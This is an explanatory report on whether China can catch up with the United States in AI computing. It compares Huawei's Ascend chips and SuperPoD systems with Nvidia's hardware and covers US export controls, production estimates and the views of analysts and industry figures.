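# Whether China can catch up in AI: chipmaking, software, developers' habits and imported chips

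## What catching up would mean

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in artificial intelligence, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Their positions differ most in hardware. Chatbots, coding agents and image generators run on specialised processors, nearly all of which are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TSMC makes chips for the American designer Nvidia, but US rules forbid Chinese firms to have their own advanced AI chips made there. Since October 2022 the US government has also restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. Chinese AI companies therefore rely increasingly on processors from Chinese designers, the largest of which is Huawei, though they still use Nvidia chips when they can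 get them.

Whether China can catch up depends on whether it has to match the best single chip, the total computing power (compute, for short) that another country can deploy, or the best AI models.

### The chip, the total and the model

Huawei's flagship AI chip of 2026 is the Ascend 950. Its stronger version, the 950DT, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and its memory is about as fast, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's comparison of the two companies, updated in September 2026, puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind. The 950DT trails Nvidia's more recent B300 by more in arithmetic than in memory speed. In the coarse 4-bit arithmetic common in running AI models, the B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion operations a second, nearly seven times the 950DT's 2 quadrillion. Its memory is only twice as fast, at 8 terabytes a second against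 4.

Total compute is roughly the number of chips times the performance of each, so a country with weaker chips can in principle make up the difference by using more of them. It can also buy foreign chips, which raises its total without improving its own best chip. China has not yet done enough of either to catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

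Besides chips, an AI model takes data, research ideas, skilled people and electricity. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), Chris McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in all four. If he is right, Chinese models could be much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. DeepSeek, for example, used the H800 for its language model, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). But the compute used to train a frontier model has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, by McGuire's figures, so a laboratory whose compute stays flat would need better and better ideas just to avoid falling further behind.

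A country can be close on one of these measures and far behind on another. It could design an excellent chip but have no factory able to make more than a few thousand. It could fill its data centres with imported chips while its own chip industry made no progress, or train a strong model on mediocre hardware but lack the machines to serve it to many users.

### What an AI chip consists of

The word "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, or the finished package that goes into a server. An AI chip in the second sense holds several dies of different kinds.

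The logic die does the calculating. Its speed depends partly on how many transistors fit into each square millimetre. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. Manufacturers cannot make a logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in a package place two or more dies side by side.

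High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sits next to the logic dies. Each HBM stack is made of ordinary memory dies and sends data to the logic die through thousands of very fine wires, much faster than ordinary memory connected through a circuit board can. Both the logic dies and the HBM rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that does no computing but carries the dense copper wiring between them. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package.

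A large model needs far more than one package. Fast links join chips into groups that can exchange data almost as if they were one machine, and slower networks join the groups. Nvidia's standard group is a rack of 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, using more chips to try to make up for each one being weaker. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems like this.

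The chips also need software to divide the work among them, move data at the right moment and translate a developer's program into instructions for the processor. Nvidia's software layer is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN, first released in 2018. Software can greatly affect how fast the same hardware runs. Epoch AI cites measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which each chip in the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (word fragments) a second with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

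Few companies do all of this. Nvidia and Huawei design chips and write the software for them. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to the think tank IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The designer then sends files describing the chip's physical layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The foundry prints many copies of the die onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Some copies are defective, and the share that work is called the yield. Other companies make the memory.

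| Part of the work | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC (China); earlier also TSMC |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT and the smaller XMC (China); earlier Samsung and SK Hynix |
| Software layer | CUDA | CANN |

Chinese chips are not always evidence of Chinese manufacturing. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. China had designed the chip but had not made its most difficult parts.

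### Training and inference

To train a model, a developer passes enormous amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, over weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Training and inference put different loads on a chip.

In training, the chip works on large batches of data at once, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations. This keeps the arithmetic units busy, and their speed tends to determine how fast training runs. Frontier training also uses tens of thousands of chips at once, and some of their arithmetic capacity goes unused whenever they wait for data from one another. McGuire lists both fast arithmetic and fast memory as requirements for training, and says memory speed is often more important than arithmetic speed for inference.

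Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole question in one go. Like training, this takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte moved. During decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time and has to read the model's parameters again for each token. Suppose a model's parameters fill 100 gigabytes and the model uses all of them for every token. A chip whose memory delivers 4 terabytes a second needs 25 milliseconds to read them once, so it cannot generate more than 40 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. At 1.6 terabytes a second, the limit is 16. Operators partly compensate by answering many users in the same pass, but because of this limit, a chip with mediocre arithmetic and good memory can still be worth having.

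Huawei has designed its 2026 range around the distinction between prefill and work that depends more on memory bandwidth. The Ascend 950PR, meant for prefill, has memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT, meant for the other work, uses the same logic dies with memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Analysts add up chips of different types by converting them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses this method, which divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, 1,979 trillion operations a second. The 950DT reaches about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as roughly half an H100e. For chips with no built-in 8-bit mode, such as the Ascend 910C, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead.

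H100e is a convenient unit, but it leaves out memory, the links between chips and software. Real workloads get only a fraction of a chip's theoretical speed, called its utilisation, and that fraction varies. The 910C has about 80% of the H100's speed on paper, but DeepSeek's researchers, cited by McGuire, put its actual performance at 60% of the H100's. The unit can also mislead about inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold. An estimate in H100e is best read as a measure of arithmetic speed, and as a rougher guide to how many users a country's chips could serve.

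### Export controls up to the end of 2024

US restrictions affect nearly every part of the chain described above. They began with Huawei. In 2020 the US Commerce Department claimed authority over any company worldwide that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. Wider controls on China followed in stages.

- October 2022: The department's export-control office began to require licences for advanced AI chips and for chipmaking tools bound for advanced Chinese factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defines these as factories making, among other things, modern logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Nvidia could no longer sell its A100 and H100 freely. It responded with the A800 and H800, on which it had cut the speed of the links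 between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second.

- July to September 2023: Japan's controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment took effect in July, and the Netherlands began to require licences for some advanced tools in September, according to the chronology of Caixin Global (2025). That same September Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone turned out to contain a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, well past the American threshold. SMIC had made it with older lithography machines, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts.

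- October 2023: Washington closed the gap through which the A800 and H800 had passed. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), dropped link speed as a test and added a limit on performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less arithmetic power but kept fast HBM, which made it poor for training and quite useful for inference.

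- December 2024: The controls reached memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), restricted HBM along with 24 further types of chipmaking equipment, and placed 140 more organisations on its list of restricted buyers. Chinese firms had seen this coming: Epoch AI estimates that Huawei and others laid in about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months before the rule took hold.

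Since then Washington has both tightened and loosened its rules on finished chips.

### Three doubts and three views

Doubts about China's prospects concern its factories, its software and its developers. In chipmaking, SMIC cannot buy the newest lithography machines, so it cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC does, and Chinese memory makers have only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

Huawei's Ascend chips may work less well with its CANN software than Nvidia's chips do with CUDA, so a Chinese laboratory would get less computing done with the same theoretical speed. Huawei's engineers could in principle fix this without a better chip factory.

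"Familiarity" here means that developers know Nvidia's tools and hardly know the Chinese ones. Their existing programs are written for CUDA, and they rely on their experience with it when a training run fails. Even if CANN were just as good, they would have to learn it and adapt their code. In practice, the effect of familiarity is hard to separate from that of software quality. A Chinese laboratory may pick Nvidia over Ascend because of the speed of the chip, the state of CANN or what its staff already know, and it is impossible to tell which from the choice alone.

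Observers hold three main views on whether China can catch up. One is that China will stay behind because its factories cannot produce enough good chips and the American lead is growing. Another is that China can catch up with its own chips by making many more of them, joining them into larger systems and improving the software through use. The third is that imported chips would close the gap in computing power, whatever happens in Chinese factories. A person can hold more than one of these views. McGuire, for example, expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia, and opposes large sales of Nvidia chips to China because he thinks they would supply what Huawei cannot.

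## The case that China will stay behind

The doubters' main argument is arithmetical, and it has four steps:

1. A chip industry's yearly output of compute is the number of chips it makes times the performance of each.
2. Export controls hold down both numbers in China: SMIC's older lithography machines limit the speed of each chip, and a shortage of HBM limits how many Huawei can finish.
3. Nvidia has access to the best factories and memory in the world, and its chips keep getting faster.
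4. China's output therefore stays a small fraction of America's, and the fraction may shrink.

Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, so moderate weaknesses in both become a severe weakness in the total. A company that makes a quarter as many chips as its rival, each a quarter as fast, produces a sixteenth of the compute.

The argument concerns only what China can make, and leaves imported chips and the quality of Chinese models aside.

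### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

In September 2026 Epoch AI put numbers on the argument. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million chips. Epoch built up Huawei's figure type by type, from the memory available for each. Multiplying its counts by rounded conversion rates, about 0.5 H100e for an Ascend 950 and 0.8 for the older 910C, gives the same total that Epoch reached:

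| Chips made in 2026 | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.5 | 0.38 million |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.5 | 0.16 million |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | 0.34 million |
| All Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 0.88 million |
| All Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is between six and seven times as fast. Its total output of computing power is therefore about 26 times Huawei's, which Epoch rounds to 25. Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's, and reaches only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

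Huawei's 1.5 million chips would be nearly double the 800,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. But the 910Cs in the table depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

### The distance between single chips

In 4-bit arithmetic the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Epoch AI appears to have divided the 35 quadrillion operations a second of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, by the Ascend 950's 2 quadrillion. McGuire had forecast a similar increase, from 5 times in late 2025 to 17 times in the second half of 2027, using the measure of processing performance in the US export rules.

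One reason to think Nvidia will keep its lead is that Huawei can expect little gain from denser transistors, which would multiply any gains from larger dies and fuller packages. SMIC's best process has about half the transistor density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a lead of about that size until 2030. When Epoch made its calculation, Huawei planned for the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950. SMIC's next process should add only about 20% to density, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies and fuller packages.

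Nvidia is making its packages larger too. It also reportedly plans to stack logic dies in its Feynman generation in 2028. Huawei plans to do this for Ascend chips in 2030. In the meantime, by Epoch's estimate, Nvidia's advantage in transistors per unit area would grow from twofold to nearly fourfold.

The ratio in any given month also depends on who has just released a chip:

| Chips compared | 4-bit operations per second (quadrillions) | Ratio | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Ratio |
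|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 and Ascend 950DT | 13.5 and 2 | 6.75 | 8 and 4 | 2 |
| Rubin and Ascend 950DT | 35 and 2 | 17.5 | 22 and 4 | 5.5 |
| Rubin and Ascend 960DT | 35 and 4 | 8.75 | 22 and 9.6 | 2.3 |

The 17.5 is therefore a peak between two releases. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the speeds in the last row and the Ascend 960's original release date, the end of 2027. At its annual conference on 17 September 2026, Huawei moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027, 李 (2026) reported from Shanghai in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！*. If Huawei keeps to that date, the arithmetic gap will then fall to about half its peak.

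A second version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter of 2027 (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*) and could narrow the gap further. Its 4-bit speed is double what observers had expected (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*). If that means double the 4 quadrillion operations per second in the earlier roadmap, the 960PR would reach 8 quadrillion, and Rubin would be only 4.4 times as fast. By this measure, the gap would be smaller at the end of 2027 than it was in 2026.

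Huawei has not yet shipped either chip, and part of the gain comes from designing for short number formats, which helps less with work that needs longer ones. A week after the conference, Somala and Bye (2026) summarised Epoch's research in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, taking the new roadmap into account. They still concluded that Huawei could "almost certainly not" close the gap, and expected it to remain around four years behind in both chip performance and output until 2030.

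Huawei's new target, by their account, is a sevenfold gain over two generations, from 2 quadrillion operations a second to about 14 quadrillion with the Ascend 970 in 2028. That is roughly the speed of the B300, which Nvidia released in 2025, so the lag would be three years. A lag of three or four years is large, but it need not grow. If two companies improve at the same rate, the one behind stays the same number of years behind, and the ratio between their chips' speeds stays the same. The roadmaps are therefore stronger evidence that the gap between single chips will persist than that it will keep widening.

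### McGuire's forecast, one year later

In his forecast of December 2025, McGuire used two scenarios for Huawei. The median case followed the high end of public estimates at the time, and the aggressive case doubled it. For Nvidia he assumed growth of 50% a year, slower than in 2025. His chip counts can now be set beside Epoch's:

| Millions of chips | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, McGuire's median case | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
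| Huawei, McGuire's aggressive case | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei, Epoch's estimate | 0.8 | 1.5 | |
| Nvidia, McGuire's assumption | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Nvidia, Epoch's estimate | 4.5 | 5.9 | |

In McGuire's median scenario, Huawei's compute output is under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027. In the aggressive scenario, it is 5% in 2025, 4% or 5% in 2026 (McGuire gives both figures) and 2% in 2027. Epoch's later estimate for 2026, just under 4%, falls between the two scenarios, so McGuire's forecast of the share has held up well.

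McGuire's chip counts have proved less accurate. The research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI cards shipped in China in 2025, according to 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). McGuire had presented that number as an aggressive assumption, at twice the highest public estimate, although Huawei's real output included some of the older and weaker 910B. For 2026, Epoch's estimate is halfway between his scenarios, and its figure for Nvidia is lower than his.

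McGuire's forecast for 2027 looks less reliable. He assumed that Huawei would make only Ascend 950s that year, but the 960DT, which is twice as fast, may now arrive in the first quarter. That change is still small compared with the gap he described. He calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half of Nvidia's compute.

### Why the gap seemed to be closing in 2025

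Fourteen months before its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI published a more hopeful account of Chinese hardware, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The report found that Chinese chips were catching up with Western ones in their specifications. In 2018 the best Western chips were roughly ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones. By July 2025 they were about three times as fast, with Nvidia's B200 doing 2,250 trillion operations a second and Huawei's 910C doing 754 trillion. The memory speed of Chinese chips had also grown faster, by about 24% a year compared with 13% elsewhere.

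Much of the difference from 2026 comes from comparing the chips on numbers of different lengths. Blablová and Rahman compared speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, while the ratios of 6.75 and 17.5 are for 4-bit arithmetic. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and Nvidia has designed its recent chips to exploit them. The B300 does 2.5 quadrillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, only 3.3 times as many as the 910C. In 4-bit arithmetic, the B300 is more than five times as fast as it is in 16-bit. The fairer comparison depends on the work, since a developer whose training run needs 16-bit numbers gets no benefit from the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic.

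The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of them reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950 relies much more on SMIC, and its two dies measure only about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei probably shrank the dies because smaller ones are less likely to contain defects. The 950 scores about a third lower than the 910C on the measure used in US export rules, which multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers. McGuire saw this decline as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling. It also means that some of China's apparent progress up to 2025 came from Taiwanese manufacturing.

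The BR100, a 2022 chip from the Chinese designer Biren, is a more extreme case. It was allegedly faster than any chip on the market at the time, and it briefly put China ahead on paper. Restrictions on TSMC kept it off the market, and Biren never produced it in large numbers.

Blablová and Rahman described a trend from 2017 to 2025, while the 2026 estimate covers future chips that both companies have announced. Epoch's view of whether China would catch up hardly changed. Blablová and Rahman already expected China to remain at least one generation behind in hardware unless export controls eroded or China solved several technical problems in record time. They thought the extra cost would put China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

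### Doubts inside China

Some of the bluntest doubts come from people who build Chinese models. On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, as ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) recounts. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen family of AI models, was asked there how likely it was that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years. He said "below 20 percent" and called even 20% very optimistic, according to Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

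Lin's reason was that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026) reports Lin saying that OpenAI could devote a great deal of its compute to research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba's team was "stretched thin" and spent most of its own on serving customers. A shortage of chips can do lasting damage in this way. Serving customers cannot wait, so the shortage mainly limits the experiments that would produce a better model later.

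Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned at the same event that the gap with the United States might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint. According to McGuire, it did so most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model of December 2025.

Lin's odds are for Chinese models overtaking their rivals, which is harder than drawing level. A Chinese laboratory could stay just behind OpenAI for years, and that would be consistent with his forecast. Laboratory heads also want more chips, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage.

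Huawei's conduct is better evidence that the shortage is real. At the September 2026 conference it admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. That may have been partly a boast about its popularity, but Huawei also gave up sales by shelving the worldwide launch of its AI chips because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

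### How far the estimates could be wrong

Nobody outside Huawei knows exactly how many chips it makes. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans gave figures of 300,000 to 400,000, according to McGuire. IDC's later count for Huawei alone was four times the department's figure. Some of the difference may come from chips that Huawei assembled in China using Taiwanese dies. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory for 2026 highly speculative.

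A rough check against Huawei's expected sales suggests that Epoch's count may be high. The company expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, about half the reported price of a card with the 950PR. Huawei may also be keeping many of the chips for its own cloud service.

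The doubters' conclusion could still hold even if Epoch has greatly underestimated Huawei's output. If Huawei made four times as many chips as Epoch estimates, in the same mix, its output in 2026 would be 3.5 million H100e, or about 15% of Nvidia's.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) start from satellite images rather than chip counts to study Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimate that it has about 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. This is strong evidence about the largest sites, but China could have more compute spread over many smaller ones.

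Huawei is also only part of China's chip industry. Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million AI cards in China in 2025, according to IDC figures reported by 腾讯科技, and Huawei's share was just under half. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head was second, with 265,000. Huawei's chips tend to be more powerful than its rivals', and Epoch AI attributes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute to Huawei. Depending on which of these two shares is used, the whole industry would produce between 1.1 and 1.8 million H100e in 2026, or 5% to 8% of Nvidia's output.

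But Nvidia is only part of the American industry. McGuire estimated that Google's 2025 AI chips had, in total, 34% as much compute as Nvidia's. If that proportion held in 2026, counting Google too would bring China's share back down to between 4% and 6%. Using one company to represent each country therefore makes little difference to the production estimate.

Some of Nvidia's chips go to China, so the gap in computing power added in the two countries is much smaller than the 25-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's production. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards to China in 2025, more than all Chinese makers combined. Counted by where the chips ended up, the United States received about seven times as much of the compute added since 2022 as China did.

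McGuire made his forecast as part of an argument for keeping export controls, on the grounds that Huawei was no real competitor. He published it just after the Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. He chose assumptions that favoured Huawei and predicted that better data would probably show an even larger American lead, but better data on Huawei's production in 2025 pointed to a smaller one. People who want to sell to China, in turn, have reasons to describe the gap as small. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "very, very close", as Blablová and Rahman note, and lobbied President Trump for permission to sell chips there. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is close to McGuire's, although Epoch was not arguing for a change in policy.

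Almost all these comparisons use manufacturers' advertised speeds, and some corrections would lower Huawei's figures. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* gives 1.56 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for the card that carries the 950PR, compared with 2 quadrillion in the roadmap. If every 950PR fell short by the same proportion in 8-bit arithmetic, Huawei's total for 2026 would drop from 0.88 to about 0.80 million H100e. Immature software lowers real performance further.

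Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory speed than on arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the Nvidia chip provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory speed per dollar. In a forecast for 2028 in which Huawei can use only Chinese-made HBM, its output is about 1% of Nvidia's in arithmetic and 3.2% in memory speed. The memory-speed figure is still very low, but it is a better guide to how many users the chips could serve.

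The most striking result for Huawei comes from the Chinese AI company MiniMax. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports that M4 produces 1,589 tokens a second on each Ascend 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300, a system built around the B300. That is far better than the two chips' advertised speeds would suggest. But the comparison is between different models, and MiniMax designed M4 to need less HBM by moving some of its working data to solid-state drives. Someone would have to run M4 on both systems to separate the chip's contribution from the model's.

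## The case that China can catch up with its own chips

Huawei accepts much of what the doubters say about Chinese factories. Its executive Eric Xu told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that mainland China "will lag behind in semiconductor manufacturing process nodes for a relatively long time". Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, proposed using the processes China has and gaining speed in other ways, above all through links fast enough to make thousands of chips work as one machine.

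A year later Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new recruits, "We are closing the gap by innovating chip architectures." His model was Apple, which did not lead in processors at first but made up for it with new architectures and better software, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, also wrote that the "effective gap is narrowing" thanks to fuller chip packages, rack-scale design and optical networks.

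"Catching up" can mean making chips good enough for what Chinese companies want to do with AI, or matching the best American hardware. Huawei has claimed both. In one speech, Xu spoke of meeting China's long-term demand with the manufacturing processes available, which requires only adequate chips, and said that Huawei's next large system would far exceed its rivals on all major metrics.

### Many weak chips in one machine

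Huawei calls a system of this kind a SuperPoD. It launched the first in March 2025 with 384 Ascend 910C chips, and its cloud service rents out the same hardware as the CloudMatrix 384. Together the chips perform about 290 quadrillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A rack of 72 Nvidia B300s, a newer chip, performs 180 quadrillion, so Huawei's system is about 60% faster but uses more than five times as many chips. The rack is far ahead in 4-bit arithmetic, at 972 quadrillion, because the 910C does not support such short formats.

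Xu announced a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for the end of 2026. It was to link up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, occupying 1,000 square metres of floor. He claimed it would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times as much computing power as the rack Nvidia planned for the second half of 2026, then called NVL144.

Nvidia's original name for the rack counted dies. The company has since renamed it NVL72, after its 72 packages, so Huawei would be using 114 times as many chips. Huawei's advantage in computing power holds up, since 8,192 Ascends reach 16.4 quintillion 4-bit operations a second, 6.5 times the 2.5 quintillion of 72 Rubin chips. But Xu was comparing 160 cabinets with a single rack, and a customer can get as much computing power from Nvidia by buying seven racks. The SuperPoD is better only if 8,192 chips on one fast network get more done than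 the same computing power spread over seven separate networks.

| System | Chips on the fast network | Speed at which each chip can send (terabytes per second) | Full speed between all chips at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD, as planned in 2025 | 8,192 | 1.0 | No |

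The speeds in the table come from Epoch AI, which halved the manufacturers' figures where these added sending and receiving together.

### Why the SuperPoD slows with distance

Nvidia's Blackwell rack has a non-blocking network, meaning that its switches have enough capacity for all 72 chips to send data at once, each at 900 gigabytes a second. Every pair of chips gets the same speed, so programmers don't need to consider which chips exchange data.

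The CloudMatrix 384 is also non-blocking, with copper cables inside each rack and optical cables between racks. In Nvidia's system, the speed drops from 900 to 100 gigabytes a second when data leaves the rack, which is a quarter of the speed between two chips at opposite ends of a CloudMatrix. A job that needs 200 chips to work closely together may therefore run better on Huawei's system than a comparison of single chips would suggest.

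Huawei could not extend this design to 8,192 chips. A non-blocking network must have enough capacity to carry everything its chips can send at once. A very large network has several tiers of switches, and every tier needs that full capacity. The Atlas 950 has less capacity in its upper tiers. It joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips have the shortest connections and the most capacity between them, while data for a distant chip crosses several links that other chips are also using.

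In a hypothetical case, each of the 1,024 chips in a pod could send 1 terabyte a second, but the links leaving the pod could carry only 256 terabytes a second in total. Traffic inside the pod would still run at full speed, but if every chip sent data to other pods at once, each could send only a quarter of a terabyte a second.

Nobody outside Huawei can replace the invented number with the real one. The terabyte a second in the table is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly. To judge the whole system, a buyer would want to know how fast one half can send data to the other, and how fast particular pairs of chips can exchange data. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has published neither figure.

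A network can still work well when its speed depends on where the chips sit. Google joins 9,216 of its own AI chips in a grid where the placement of the work also matters. Nvidia could build something similar, but it would need more switches and optical parts, which use power and can fail, and software that tracks each chip's position. It has less reason to accept these drawbacks because its chips are stronger. It is still enlarging its systems, though. It plans one with 576 chips for 2028, and the number could reach 1,152 with the Feynman generation.

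### Which work suits a large pod

Large pods suit mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. An operator can spread the experts over many chips so that each chip stores only a few. Each chip then has fewer parameters to read from memory, which eases the main limit on generating answers.

The chips have to pass tokens to one another constantly, but the messages are tiny. Huawei says 96% of them are two bytes long. At that size, the delay of each message matters more than how much data a link can carry, so the SuperPoD's weaker links have little effect on its performance. Xu said the delay between chips in different cabinets is 2.1 microseconds, compared with about 3 for existing technology.

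A pod helps much less when distant chips must keep exchanging large blocks of data. If a developer splits every layer of a model across a group of chips, for example, the chips must combine their partial results after each layer, and the slowest link delays the whole group. Developers keep such groups close together, and Nvidia's 72 powerful chips on full-speed links do well at this. A small model that fits on a few chips gains almost nothing from the thousands of others in the pod.

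Training a large model involves both kinds of traffic, so the benefit depends on how well the software places the work. Huawei's evidence for the benefit is thin. In a cluster of 100,000 chips built from ordinary eight-chip servers, communication takes up more than 40% of training time, according to the company's September 2026 keynote, as reported in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026). In a simulation by Huawei's own laboratory, building the cluster from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips raised utilisation 2.75-fold. At the same conference, another Huawei executive, Yang Chaobin, said it rose from 20% to 35%, a 1.75-fold gain, as 李 reported. Even the smaller gain would be valuable, but a comparison with eight-chip servers does not show how a SuperPoD performs against Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

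Customers are buying the systems. Huawei had installed more than 300 of the 384-chip version by September 2025. A year later it had installed more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each holds all 384 chips, together they contain at least 384,000, more than a third of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to have made by the end of 2026. Some buyers may have chosen the design on its merits, while others could not get enough Nvidia chips.

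### A faster roadmap with smaller pods

Xu promised a new Ascend generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. Huawei met the first deadline, with the 950PR in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. In September 2026 David Wang, the company's rotating chairman, added an Ascend 980 to the roadmap, due in 2029, a year after the 970.

The 960PR is the best argument for the roadmap. Huawei puts its speed at 8 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, 李 reported. Xu had planned that speed for the Ascend 970 at the end of 2028, so Huawei would reach it five quarters early. Peddie cautions that some of the new figures still lack a datasheet.

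Most of the gain has to come from larger packages. Nvidia's Blackwell contains about twice as much logic silicon as the Ascend 950, so Huawei could double the amount in its own package without exceeding what Nvidia was already shipping.

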